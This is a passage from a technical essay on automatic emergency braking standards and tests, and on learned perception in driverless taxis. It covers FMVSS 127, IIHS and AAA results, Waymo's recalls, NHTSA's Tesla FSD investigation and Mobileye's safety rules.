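| Stopped car | 10–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Car driving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Car 12–40 m ahead that brakes | 50 or 80 km/h | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right at 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult crossing from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
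| Child crossing from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the path | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult walking along the path | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |

In some tests the driver also brakes, but only hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g (about 4 m/s²), so the system has to supply the rest of the braking. The dark tests use no more than 0.2 lux of ambient light, roughly that of a full moon, with separate runs for low beams and high beams.

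Two further tests check for false braking. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. It must not add 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) or more to the driver's braking. The typical Tesla slowdown that NHTSA investigated, about 3.4 m/s², would have exceeded this limit if it had happened on the plate.

These tests can catch a car that brakes for every steel plate, but they can't measure rare errors. Suppose a car brakes for no reason once every 28 hours, at random. Each test run lasts about five seconds, so it has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of catching the error.

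The standard also excludes many of the places where owners reported false braking. The test road is dry, straight and almost level, with no bridge or sign overhead. Apart from the test objects, nothing may stand within 7.4 m of the car's path, which rules out guardrails. Testers don't drive towards a low sun. The general requirement to operate at up to 145 km/h applies only under these conditions, so a car could comply even if its automatic brake did nothing in heavy rain.

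Both fatal Ford crashes of 2024 happened at night, at 116 to 120 km/h. At those speeds the standard requires the brake to operate, but none of its tests would check whether the car could avoid a stopped vehicle.

The standard is stricter about letting drivers switch the brake off. Manufacturers may not provide an off switch, except in police vehicles and for situations such as towing. In nearly all cases, the brake must be fully active again each time the car starts.

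### The proposed delay

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate to September 2031, and to September 2032 for small manufacturers. According to *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, preliminary tests of model-year 2025 cars indicated that current systems have difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no failure rates. The agency also asked for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking.

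In 2024 the agency had been more optimistic. It reported that many cars from model years 2019 and 2020 had repeatedly avoided the test targets, even at speeds above those in its existing procedures. It expected most cars to need only new software, and 5% to need an added radar. It estimated that the standard would cost $354 million a year and prevent 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries each year. By those figures, a two-year delay could lead to about 720 more deaths, or fewer if many cars meet the standard early.

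NHTSA now fears that manufacturers may be unable to certify some models by 2029 and would then have to stop selling them, according to the notice that Land Line quotes. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group argues that the industry has already had more than five years and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. It also finds it odd that the government is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking too. However, the 90% figure does not measure how many cars could pass the new tests.

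The carmakers' association sued in January 2025 to overturn the standard. The court paused the case the following month, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The association considers it unrealistic to require cars to avoid collisions at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), and warns that the rule would make cars brake erratically (Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*).

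False braking should be more common at higher speeds, because the system has to brake earlier. A driver who swerves at 5 m/s² moves 2 m to the side in about 0.9 seconds at any speed. A car braking at 7 m/s² has to start 1.0 second before contact at 50 km/h, but 1.6 seconds before at 80 km/h. At 50 km/h, the system can therefore wait until the driver has almost no time left to steer around the obstacle, but at 80 km/h it has to brake while the driver may still be about to change lanes.

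The carmakers' argument is weaker between 80 and 100 km/h. At those speeds, the standard requires the car to avoid a collision only when the driver is already braking, and the driver's braking is good evidence that the danger is real.

Insurance Journal (2025) reports that NHTSA planned to add pedestrian braking to its U.S. consumer ratings for the 2026 model year but postponed this by a year at the carmakers' request.

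### Passing a test and failing nearby

Suppose an engineer wants a car to pass the stopped-car test with as little false braking as possible. To stop from 80 km/h at 7 m/s², the car must start braking no later than about 1.6 seconds before contact, so the engineer sets the limit there. The table shows how the car then brakes in situations just outside the test.

| Speed and road | Result |
|---|---|
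| 80 km/h, dry | Car stops 0.3 m short |
| 90 km/h, dry | Car hits at 29 km/h |
| 100 km/h, dry | Car hits at 44 km/h |
| 120 km/h, dry | Car hits at 69 km/h |
| 80 km/h, wet (braking at 5 m/s²) | Car hits at 42 km/h |

*Calculated for a stopped car ahead, brakes that respond instantly and a driver who does nothing.*

The brake still helps in every row. But a buyer who knows only that the car passed the test can't tell how much it would slow down from 100 km/h, or whether it would brake at all.

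FMVSS 127 makes this kind of tuning harder than a test at a few fixed speeds, because NHTSA may choose any speed within each range. The targets vary much less. The car ahead is always a dummy car with a specified shape, facing away from the approaching car. The pedestrian is one of two mannequins, an adult or a child. A detector that recognises these targets reliably may still miss a real object that looks different.

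The original IIHS braking test used a dummy car and only two speeds, 12 and 25 mph. By the end of 2022, every car tested was earning the top rating. IIHS (2024) then introduced a harder test at 31, 37 and 43 mph and added a dummy motorcycle and a real semitrailer. Of the first ten small SUVs tested, one was rated good, two acceptable, three marginal and four poor.

Even the marginal cars did better than the old test had required for its top rating, so these results don't make the old ratings wrong. But a top rating at 25 mph had shown little about how well a car would brake at 43 mph.

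### Motorcycles and trailers

IIHS changed the targets because its crash research had found AEB less effective at preventing collisions with motorcycles and larger trucks than with cars. The new test places the dummy car and the dummy motorcycle in the centre of the lane in some runs and to one side in others. For four of the SUVs, the results depended heavily on the target.

| Vehicle | Dummy car | Dummy motorcycle |
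|---|---|---|
| Subaru Forester (good) | Avoided at every speed | Avoided at 31 and 37 mph; slowed by 30 mph on average before impact at 43 mph |
| Honda CR-V (acceptable) | Stopped or nearly stopped in every run | Stopped or nearly stopped at 31 and 37 mph; inconsistent at 43 mph |
| Ford Escape (marginal) | Avoided at 31 mph; slowed modestly at higher speeds | Avoided at 31 mph; slowed modestly at higher speeds |
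| Chevrolet Equinox (poor) | Slowed modestly at 31 mph | Hardly slowed |

The Equinox warned its driver in time about the car and the trailer, but gave a late warning or none in most runs with the motorcycle. The results don't show whether this was because a motorcycle's image is narrow or because the software required stronger evidence for motorcycles.

The runs with a trailer test only whether the car warns the driver. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* explains that an engineer drives towards the trailer and steers out of the lane before impact. A good rating therefore isn't evidence that a car will brake for a trailer. The trailer is also lined up with the lane, so the test doesn't cover trailers crossing the road, like those in the Williston and Delray Beach crashes.

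Cars have improved quickly under the new test. In February 2025, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles earned good or acceptable ratings, according to Claims Journal's *IIHS Test Shows Automakers Making Strides on Front Crash Prevention* (2025). By its 2026 awards, IIHS had given either rating to more than 77% of the 2026 models it had tested. The Mazda CX-5 went from poor to good after its 2026 redesign, according to IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards*.

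Some of this progress probably carries over to real traffic, since better sensors and detectors help with many objects. But manufacturers know the targets and speeds in advance, so a rising score could reflect either general improvement or tuning to the test. Testing with a target that engineers had not prepared for would give better evidence of general improvement.

### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

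In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove a 2023 CR-V, CX-5 and Forester at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing the road at night. They dressed the mannequin in black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips placed to make a walking person's movements visible. They used light towers to set the average light level at the crossing to 0, 10 or 20 lux.

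The CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of the runs, the CX-5 in 88% and the Forester in 2%. The table shows how much the two weaker systems slowed the cars.

| Clothing and lights | CR-V | CX-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Black, low beams, no road lighting | 0% | 30% |
| Black, high beams, no road lighting | 40% | 68% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% |

Reflective strips help human drivers recognise a person at night, but the CX-5 did worse with them than with plain black clothing, possibly because bright strips on a dark body break up the outline that a detector has learned to expect. More road lighting helped the CX-5 when the mannequin wore black, but the effect was inconsistent across the cars and outfits. Kidd and Spivey conclude that the hardware may be inadequate or the detection software "too brittle" for the ways pedestrians look at night.

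The Forester stopped in all but one run, so the task was possible with equipment already on sale in 2023. Three cars are too few to show how common the weakness was, and testing at a single speed doesn't show what the Forester would do at higher speeds.

Later tests suggest that the problem remains. AAA (2025) tested 2024 and 2025 model-year cars at 25 mph, by day and at night, with a target wearing either ordinary clothes or high-visibility work clothing. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, the tests showed promising progress overall but mixed results with the high-visibility clothing. Roadside assistance workers are among the people most likely to wear it, and vehicles killed an average of 23 of them a year between 2020 and 2024.

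The FMVSS 127 tests might not reveal such failures. They take place either in daylight of at least 2,000 lux or in near-total darkness, so none matches the 10 or 20 lux of Kidd and Spivey's lit crossing. A pedestrian crosses from the left only in the daylight tests, and no test includes a cyclist or a person pushing a bicycle. The tests therefore don't cover a case like that of Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle from the left, at night, under street lights.

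### Crossing traffic

The standard's car tests all imitate rear-end collisions. According to NHTSA's figures for 2019, such collisions made up about a third of all US crashes but only 7% of fatal ones. Collisions at an angle, many of them at junctions, made up 18% of fatal crashes.

In 2022, AAA tested automatic emergency braking in a Chevrolet, a Ford, a Honda and a Toyota. The cars avoided a stopped car ahead in 17 of 20 runs at 30 mph and in about 30% of runs at 40 mph. None of them avoided a crossing or left-turn collision, according to Streetsblog USA's *Study Automatic Emergency Braking Systems Fail at Deadliest Crash Speeds* (2022). NHTSA's track tests six years earlier had the same result. AAA's *Braking Bad Automatic Emergency Braking Absent When You Need It Most* (2022) attributes 39.2% of deaths in certain crashes between two passenger vehicles to crossing and left-turn collisions.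 The figure leaves out crashes in which the striking vehicle had already skidded or left the road.

Since then, some manufacturers have added automatic braking at junctions. In November 2026, AAA published results from 74 test runs with four 2026 models that include it as standard: the Chevrolet Equinox, Ford Explorer, Hyundai Tucson and Tesla Model Y. CollisionWeek's *AAA Finds Intersection AEB Handles Left Turns* (2026) reports that all four avoided every collision in a standardised left-turn test. When another vehicle turned into the car's path, only the Tesla avoided a collision.

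AAA also repeated the left turn without the turn signal, and the Tucson did not respond, although the danger was the same. Hyundai's software may use the signal to decide whether the driver intends to turn, which would reduce false braking for oncoming cars that are going to pass safely. But drivers often forget to signal, and those who have not noticed an oncoming car may be distracted in other ways too. A test that always includes the signal would not reveal this failure.

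### A barrier outside the brake's categories

FMVSS 127 has no test with a fixed object either. Collisions with fixed objects made up 29% of fatal US crashes in 2019, though in many of them the car had first run off the road, and by then it is often too late to brake for an obstacle.

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7, a Chinese electric car, hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province, killing three people. According to Xiaomi's statement three days later, the car was travelling at 116 km/h with its driver-assistance system on when it reached roadworks that closed its lane. The system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car. The driver took over about a second later, and the car was still travelling at about 97 km/h shortly before impact.

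Xiaomi said that the car's separate emergency brake worked between 8 and 135 km/h and responded to vehicles, pedestrians and two-wheelers. It did not respond to objects such as traffic cones, water-filled barriers, rocks or animals. The car's speed was well within the brake's range, but a concrete barrier was not one of the objects it was designed to respond to. The speed range alone would have misled a driver about what the brake could do.

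To stop the car from 116 km/h, an automatic braking system that could recognise barriers would have had to recognise this one at night from at least 74 m away. It would also have had to avoid reacting to every barrier beside a bend.

### How many crashes AEB prevents

IIHS estimates that, despite these gaps, AEB prevents as many as half of all front-to-rear collisions. In January 2025, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data, published a larger analysis. It matched records of 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police crash reports. Vehicles with AEB had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than those without it. The reduction grew from 46% in the oldest models to 52% in the newest.

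In track tests at up to 35 mph, 2024 models avoided every forward collision, while models from 2017 and 2018 avoided 51%, according to AAA's *Safety Progress in New AEB Technology* (2024).

The evidence is weaker for pedestrians. IIHS found that pedestrian braking reduces the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, but its *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* describes the effect on dark roads as negligible. The partnership's analysis found a reduction of only 9% in crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles.

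Manufacturers can't tune a car to studies that compare crashes on real roads. But drivers choose their own cars, and those who choose more safety equipment may also drive more carefully. Police reports omit many minor collisions and any false braking that doesn't end in a crash. By the time the data are complete, the cars are several years old.

An automatic braking system can halve the number of crashes and still be unreliable in less common conditions, because an average gives most weight to the most common ones. NHTSA's figures for 2019 show how much conditions differ between minor and fatal rear-end crashes.

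| Rear-end crashes in which a car or light truck hit the vehicle ahead | Damage only | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| In daylight | 80% | 51% |
| On roads with a limit of 65 mph or more | 10% | 38% |

If a brake prevents 55% of rear-end crashes on slower roads and none where the limit is 65 mph or more, it prevents about 50% of the crashes that cause only property damage but 34% of the fatal ones. A study that counted all crashes together would report a reduction of roughly half, almost the same as if the brake worked equally well on every road.

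The difference can be even larger for pedestrians, because 77% of those who die are hit in the dark. A brake that prevented none of these deaths and half of the rest would reduce pedestrian deaths by only about 12%.

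## Learned perception in driverless taxis: what it repairs and what it does not

In October 2005, two years before Talos ignored slow cars, a driverless Volkswagen called Stanley won a DARPA race across the Mojave Desert. Its engineers at Stanford University used a threshold rule to find obstacles and had a computer fit the rule's limits to recordings of a person driving. Driverless taxis now depend on learned detectors, in which a computer fits far more than a few limits.

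### A threshold fitted to a person's driving

Stanley's lasers measured the height of the ground ahead. The software divided the ground into small squares and looked for squares in which two measured points differed in height by more than a set limit. The lasers often measured the two points at different moments, and the car had pitched on the rough track in between. If the software's estimate of the car's tilt was off by half a degree, a point 20 m away seemed 17 cm too high or too low, so flat ground could look like a step.

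Thrun and colleagues (2006), in *Stanley*, therefore made the rule a test of probability. A square counted as an obstacle only if

*P(|z₁ − z₂| > δ) > α*

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the true heights of the two points, *δ* is the height limit and *α* the required probability. The more time had passed between the two measurements, the more error the software allowed for.

To find good values, a person drove Stanley over different kinds of terrain. The software labelled the ground under the wheels as free and strips on either side as obstacles. Many of the obstacle labels were wrong, since a driver doesn't use all the good ground, but nobody had to label anything by hand. A computer then adjusted the limits and the error model so that the rule matched the labels as closely as possible.

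At first, Stanley mistook 12% of the objects ahead for obstacles, according to *Robo-Race Winner Got Smart* (2005). After the fitting, the rate was one in 50,000. These figures cover only false positives, which a rule could avoid entirely by never reporting an obstacle. Stanley's victory is some evidence that it also missed few real obstacles.

The race was also simpler than city driving. DARPA gave the robots a corridor 3 to 30 m wide, marked by 2,935 waypoints, with a speed limit for each part. Stanley had to find the road and avoid obstacles, but it had almost no traffic to predict.

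### How a learned detector finds an object

Designs differ between companies. A typical detector for a car with cameras, lidar and radar works as follows:

1. The software puts all measurements into one coordinate system and corrects the lidar points for the car's own movement during the sweep.
2. A neural network, which is a long chain of weighted sums with fitted weights, converts each camera picture into a grid of numbers. Early steps in the chain produce high values for simple patterns such as edges, and later steps for larger patterns such as wheels.
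3. Another network does the same for the lidar and radar points, which the software has sorted into a map of small squares seen from above.
4. The software transfers the camera values to this map and combines them with the others. It often adds maps from the previous second or so, which contain information about movement.
5. For each square, the network calculates a score between 0 and 1 for every category. It also estimates the position, size, heading and speed of a box around the possible object.
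6. Neighbouring squares often produce boxes for the same object, so the software keeps the one with the highest score. It then discards all boxes with scores below a cut-off.

The score comes from a sum of evidence *s*, which the network converts with the formula

*p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)*

During training, the computer compares each score with a label. A common penalty for a score *p* is −ln *p* if the object is there and −ln(1 − *p*) if it isn't. For a real car, a score of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gets a penalty of 2.3. The computer works out how each weight affects the total penalty, changes all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over millions of examples.

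In a greatly simplified example, the sum starts at −5, a clear camera image of a car adds 4, a complete lidar outline adds 3, and a matching radar echo adds 2.

| What the sensors deliver | Sum | Score for "vehicle" |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image, lidar outline and radar echo | 4 | 0.98 |
| Camera image and radar echo, but no complete lidar outline | 1 | 0.73 |
| Radar echo only | −3 | 0.05 |

*Invented figures. In a real network, the evidence is spread over many weights and has no such labels.*

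A rule that required all three would reject the car in the second row, which might be half hidden behind a van. The detector accepts it with a lower score, because strong evidence from one source can make up for missing evidence from another.

Learned perception helps with unusual shapes. A rule that requires a width of at least 1.5 m misses a motorcycle, but a learned detector can still give it a high score based on its wheels and rider if the training data contain enough motorcycles. Developers can also train the detector on vehicles seen from every side, whereas the target set at Williston covered only rear views.

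Partial views also become less of a problem. People who label training data usually draw the box around the whole car, even if part of it is hidden, so the network learns to predict the full box. The estimated centre of a car then stays roughly in place as more of the car comes into view, whereas in Talos's software such an object seemed to move.

Software with learned perception can recognise a slow or stopped car by its shape, so it doesn't need a minimum-speed threshold like Talos's 3 m/s. But it still has to predict separately whether the car is about to pull out.

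### Limits that engineers still choose

The cut-off in the last step is a threshold rule. A cut-off of 0.5 keeps the half-hidden car in the table on the list of objects, but a cut-off of 0.8 removes it, and the software that plans the taxi's path then has no record that anything was there.

Engineers also choose the categories, and this choice affects the training. If "fallen tree" is not on the list, nobody labels the fallen trees in the recordings, and the training treats them as background. The penalty then pushes the network to give fallen trees low scores. More data of the same kind would make this worse, because each additional unlabelled tree would count as another example of background.

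A better detector also leaves the hand-set rules for tracking, prediction and braking unchanged, including any like those that Uber attached to categories.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, operates driverless taxis equipped with cameras, lidar and radar. Waymo reports that they had driven the following distances without a human driver through March 2026.

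| Area | Million miles |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 80.6 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 67.1 |
| Los Angeles | 51.8 |
| Austin | 15.8 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 |
| Total | 220.6 |

CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo's results for these miles. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed and 82% fewer with any reported injury. By November, Waymo was citing 95% for serious injuries, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026).

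For the comparison, Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. It counts its own crashes regardless of fault. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, had used the same approach at 56.7 million miles and separated the crashes into 11 types.

Waymo says the 94% reduction amounts to 47 fewer serious crashes, which implies that its cars had about three where human drivers would have had about 50. With so few crashes, chance could have affected the percentage. If the human benchmark is exact, three crashes are compatible with a true reduction of between about 82% and 99%, which is large even at the low end.

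A distance of 220 million miles is still too short to say much about deaths. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the US, so at that rate we would expect two or three deaths over this distance.

Critics mostly object to the data. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* notes that companies must report crashes of self-driving vehicles but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies don't, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. IIHS adds that even Waymo's figures are hard to compare directly with those of human drivers, partly because police records have gaps, though these matter less for serious injuries. Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete.

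Waymo states that its human benchmarks cover ordinary streets, so the comparison doesn't cover motorways. The record is strong evidence that the service as a whole is safer than human driving on those streets. It can't show how much of the benefit comes from learned perception, because a computer also never drives drunk or looks at a phone, and Waymo chooses where and in what weather its cars operate.

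### What Waymo recalled

A recall of driverless taxis usually means a software update. The manufacturer writes the recall report and files it with NHTSA, so the causes below are Waymo's account. The last column gives the stage at which each error occurred.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup, February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same pickup | Prediction |
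| Utility pole, June 2024 | 672 | One car hit a pole | Perception, together with a gap in the map |
| Gates and chains, May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit barriers 16 times | Perception or response, not stated which |
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars drove on while buses were still stopped | Prediction, together with a wrong priority |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | One car slowed for deep water but drove on | Response |
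| Motorway roadworks, July 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered closed areas 13 times | Perception, wrong priority or both |

#### The towed pickup

In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approached from behind in that lane and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was injured.

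In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo attributes both collisions to its software wrongly predicting how the towed pickup would move. The software had detected the pickup, but the pickup was not following the tow truck the way a towed vehicle normally does. Waymo does not say what the software predicted, or whether the prediction came from a written rule or a learned model.

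A vehicle normally moves in roughly the direction it points. If a program assumes this of a vehicle that is being dragged while pointing 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the predicted position is 3.4 m too far to one side, almost a full lane, after only 10 m.

The second collision shows a disadvantage of running the same software in every Waymo car: if one misjudged a situation, the next was likely to misjudge it too. Most human drivers who came upon the pickup would probably have avoided it, and one driver's mistake would not have made the next driver's more likely. An update also reaches every car, and Waymo began installing one nine days after the collisions.

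#### The utility pole

In May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), four things had to coincide:

- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score".
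- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car keep away.

The car had therefore detected the pole but underestimated the harm of hitting it. Such a score keeps the car from braking for leaves and plastic bags, but it also means that a learned estimate can override a correct detection. Waymo doesn't explain how low the score had to be or whether an engineer chose the limit.

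The weakness had probably gone unnoticed elsewhere because of the map. Where the map showed a hard edge in front of a pole, the car stayed away from the pole regardless of the damage score. Waymo updated both the software and the map, and all its cars had both updates 16 days after the crash.

#### Gates and chains

In May 2024, NHTSA asked Waymo about seven collisions with gates or chains since December 2022. Waymo later reported nine more. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to how the software detected the object "or" how it responded. Some may have had one cause and some the other, but readers can't tell which from the wording.

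Chains are hard for the sensors themselves to detect. Lidar beams set 0.1 degrees apart are about 5 cm apart at 30 m, so a chain 2 cm thick can hang between two of them. A gate with thin bars returns only scattered points, and the sensors detect the open road behind it.

Waymo writes that its new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, a weaker claim than saying it eliminated them. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December 2024, while Waymo was still installing the software across its fleet.

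#### School buses

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove on too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to two parts of the software. Waymo had designed its cars to stay out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. That design had caused no such problem until an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and needing to move.

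Each part could be reasonable by itself, since getting out of the way of a bus is usually right and the new prediction method may have been better on average. Waymo's remedy was to prioritize waiting for the bus over clearing its path. The company doesn't disclose whether engineers wrote the original priority by hand.

Police or school authorities issued 12 citations for this behaviour, and no collisions occurred. Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA was examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after the installation. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

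Some of the later incidents may have other causes. According to Head Topics, in January 2026 a car stopped for a school bus, then drove on after a remote employee gave it a mistaken confirmation. Such an error falls outside the three stages. The NTSB is investigating that month's incidents in Austin.

#### Water, roadworks and hand signals

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that, in April 2026, detected water that might be too deep on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, and still drove in. The car had perceived the hazard but failed to respond correctly. While Waymo developed a permanent fix, it changed the conditions the cars were designed to operate in and kept them off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

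Failures at roadworks are harder to classify. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers six cars that drove past signs closing a motorway ramp in Phoenix and seven near San Francisco that drove between the cones of a closed lane. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the roadworks, given priority to avoiding another hazard, or both.

Waymo's cars had further incidents in roadworks after the update. California then barred the company from its motorways in November 2026, and Waymo stopped all its motorway trips in the country, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). Waymo filed another recall for closed lanes and one for junctions where police direct traffic by hand.

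AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes the crash behind the hand-signal recall. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved off and collided with another vehicle. The software had apparently recognized the signal but stopped applying it once the officer was out of sight. Uber's software similarly discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions.

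### Conditions that are rare in the training data

Training reduces the average penalty over all examples, so common situations influence the weights most. If one example in 10,000 shows thick fog, failing on every foggy example may only lower a detector's score from 99% to 98.99%. Developers can collect more foggy examples or count them more heavily, but only if they know that fog is a problem.

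Training does nothing to make the network's score correct for a situation entirely missing from the examples. The network still produces a score, which may be high or low, so its errors are harder to foresee than those of a written rule. Nobody could have predicted from the weights of Waymo's software that a wooden pole in an alley would get a low damage score.

Developers therefore have to find such errors by testing, and rare situations require a lot of testing. Suppose that one kind of towed vehicle appears once in 10 million miles. In 220 million miles, the cars would meet it about 22 times. Even if they handled it correctly every time, developers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the cars fail in fewer than about 13% of such encounters.

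Simulation can supply more examples of a situation, but someone has to think of it first. Waymo discovered its problems with the towed pickup and the pole when its cars hit them. A fleet that shares what each car records has an advantage over human drivers in such situations, but only after one of its cars has failed.

### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

Poor visibility is particularly difficult because it makes the data worse. In thick fog, a picture of an empty road can be almost identical to one of a road with a hidden car, so a detector gives both a low score for vehicles. A low score can therefore mean either that the road is clear or that the camera can't show whether it is.

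When Tesla gave up radar in 2021, it added a separate program to distinguish these cases. The program is meant to detect when the cameras' view is no longer good enough and to warn the driver. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA moved its investigation of this program to an engineering analysis, which now covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars with Full Self-Driving (FSD).

NHTSA has linked nine crashes to the suspected defect, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, it found that the program that checks the cameras either failed to recognise conditions such as glare and dust or gave no warning until just before impact. In further crashes that it found in Tesla's replies, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The checking program can therefore fail in the same conditions as the detector it is supposed to check.

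Tesla began working on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis was that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla also described gaps in how it labels its data, which NHTSA believes may have led the company to report too few crashes.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which includes several questions about the limits inside the learned system. The agency asked for the cut-off at which the program reports poor visibility, the program's counts of correct and false alarms, and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. It also asked which updates were meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they had made the system miss more.

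NHTSA also wants all material related to an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. It asks how much Tesla's newer way of processing camera data, "direct photon counting", reduces the effect of glare. It also asks why Tesla changed the degraded-vision warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the sound. In the letter, the agency quotes Musk's public statement that FSD "can operate in all conditions" and asks Tesla whether such statements are accurate.

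Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, and NHTSA has not announced a result. The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes how, on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed motorway in California and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on or that poor visibility played a part.

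If the car can at least estimate how far it can see, a written rule could limit the damage by keeping the stopping distance within that range. With 60 m of visibility, a response time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the highest safe speed is about 73 km/h. The rule needs no list of objects, but it fails if the program overestimates visibility, the kind of error NHTSA is investigating.

### Detecting occupied space without naming it

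Some developers add a second kind of detection that doesn't depend on identifying objects. The software divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates whether each one is occupied. Researchers call the result an occupancy grid.

The classic version combines measurements by multiplying odds. Suppose the odds that a cell is occupied are 1 to 99 before any measurement, and a laser echo from the cell is ten times as likely if it is occupied as if it is empty. One echo raises the odds to 10 to 99, a second to about even, and a third to about 10 to 1. A beam that passes through the cell lowers the odds again. Newer versions use a neural network to estimate occupancy, and developers can take many of the training labels directly from lidar measurements instead of having people draw boxes.

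This method can detect a fallen tree, a concrete barrier or a trailer seen from the side without having a category for any of them. It can also mark a cell as unknown if no beam has reached it, so the software doesn't have to treat the space behind a parked van as empty. It can still miss a thin chain, for the same reason that other lidar methods do.

Occupied space is not always an obstacle, though. Steam, spray, leaves and drifting plastic bags also fill cells, and a car that brakes for all of them will again brake unnecessarily. If the software instead estimates which of them are harmless, it again depends on something like Waymo's damage score.

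Categories are also still needed for other decisions. The law requires a driver to stop for a school bus because it is a school bus, even when the next lane is free. A person standing at the kerb fills similar cells to a post of the same size, but the person might step into the road.

### Mobileye's formal safety rules

Instead of changing how the car detects objects, a developer can put a written limit on what the learned driver may do. In 2017, researchers at Mobileye proposed a set of such rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The best-known one sets the smallest gap to the vehicle ahead:

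*d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)*

Here *vᵣ* is the speed of the car behind and *v_f* is the speed of the vehicle in front. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can, at *B*, and the car behind accelerates at *a* during its response time *ρ*, then brakes at no less than *b*. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

If both vehicles travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 6 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s², the required gap is 39 m, or 1.3 seconds of travel. If the vehicle ahead is stopped, the required gap is 95 m. Unlike a fixed time-to-contact threshold, the formula adjusts the gap to speed and requires one even when both vehicles travel equally fast.

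The gap a car must keep behind a moving vehicle depends heavily on the response time and braking rate that people choose. With a response time of one second and braking of only 4 m/s², the gap grows to 103 m. In dense traffic, other drivers would constantly move into such a gap, and the car would have to slow down each time to restore it.

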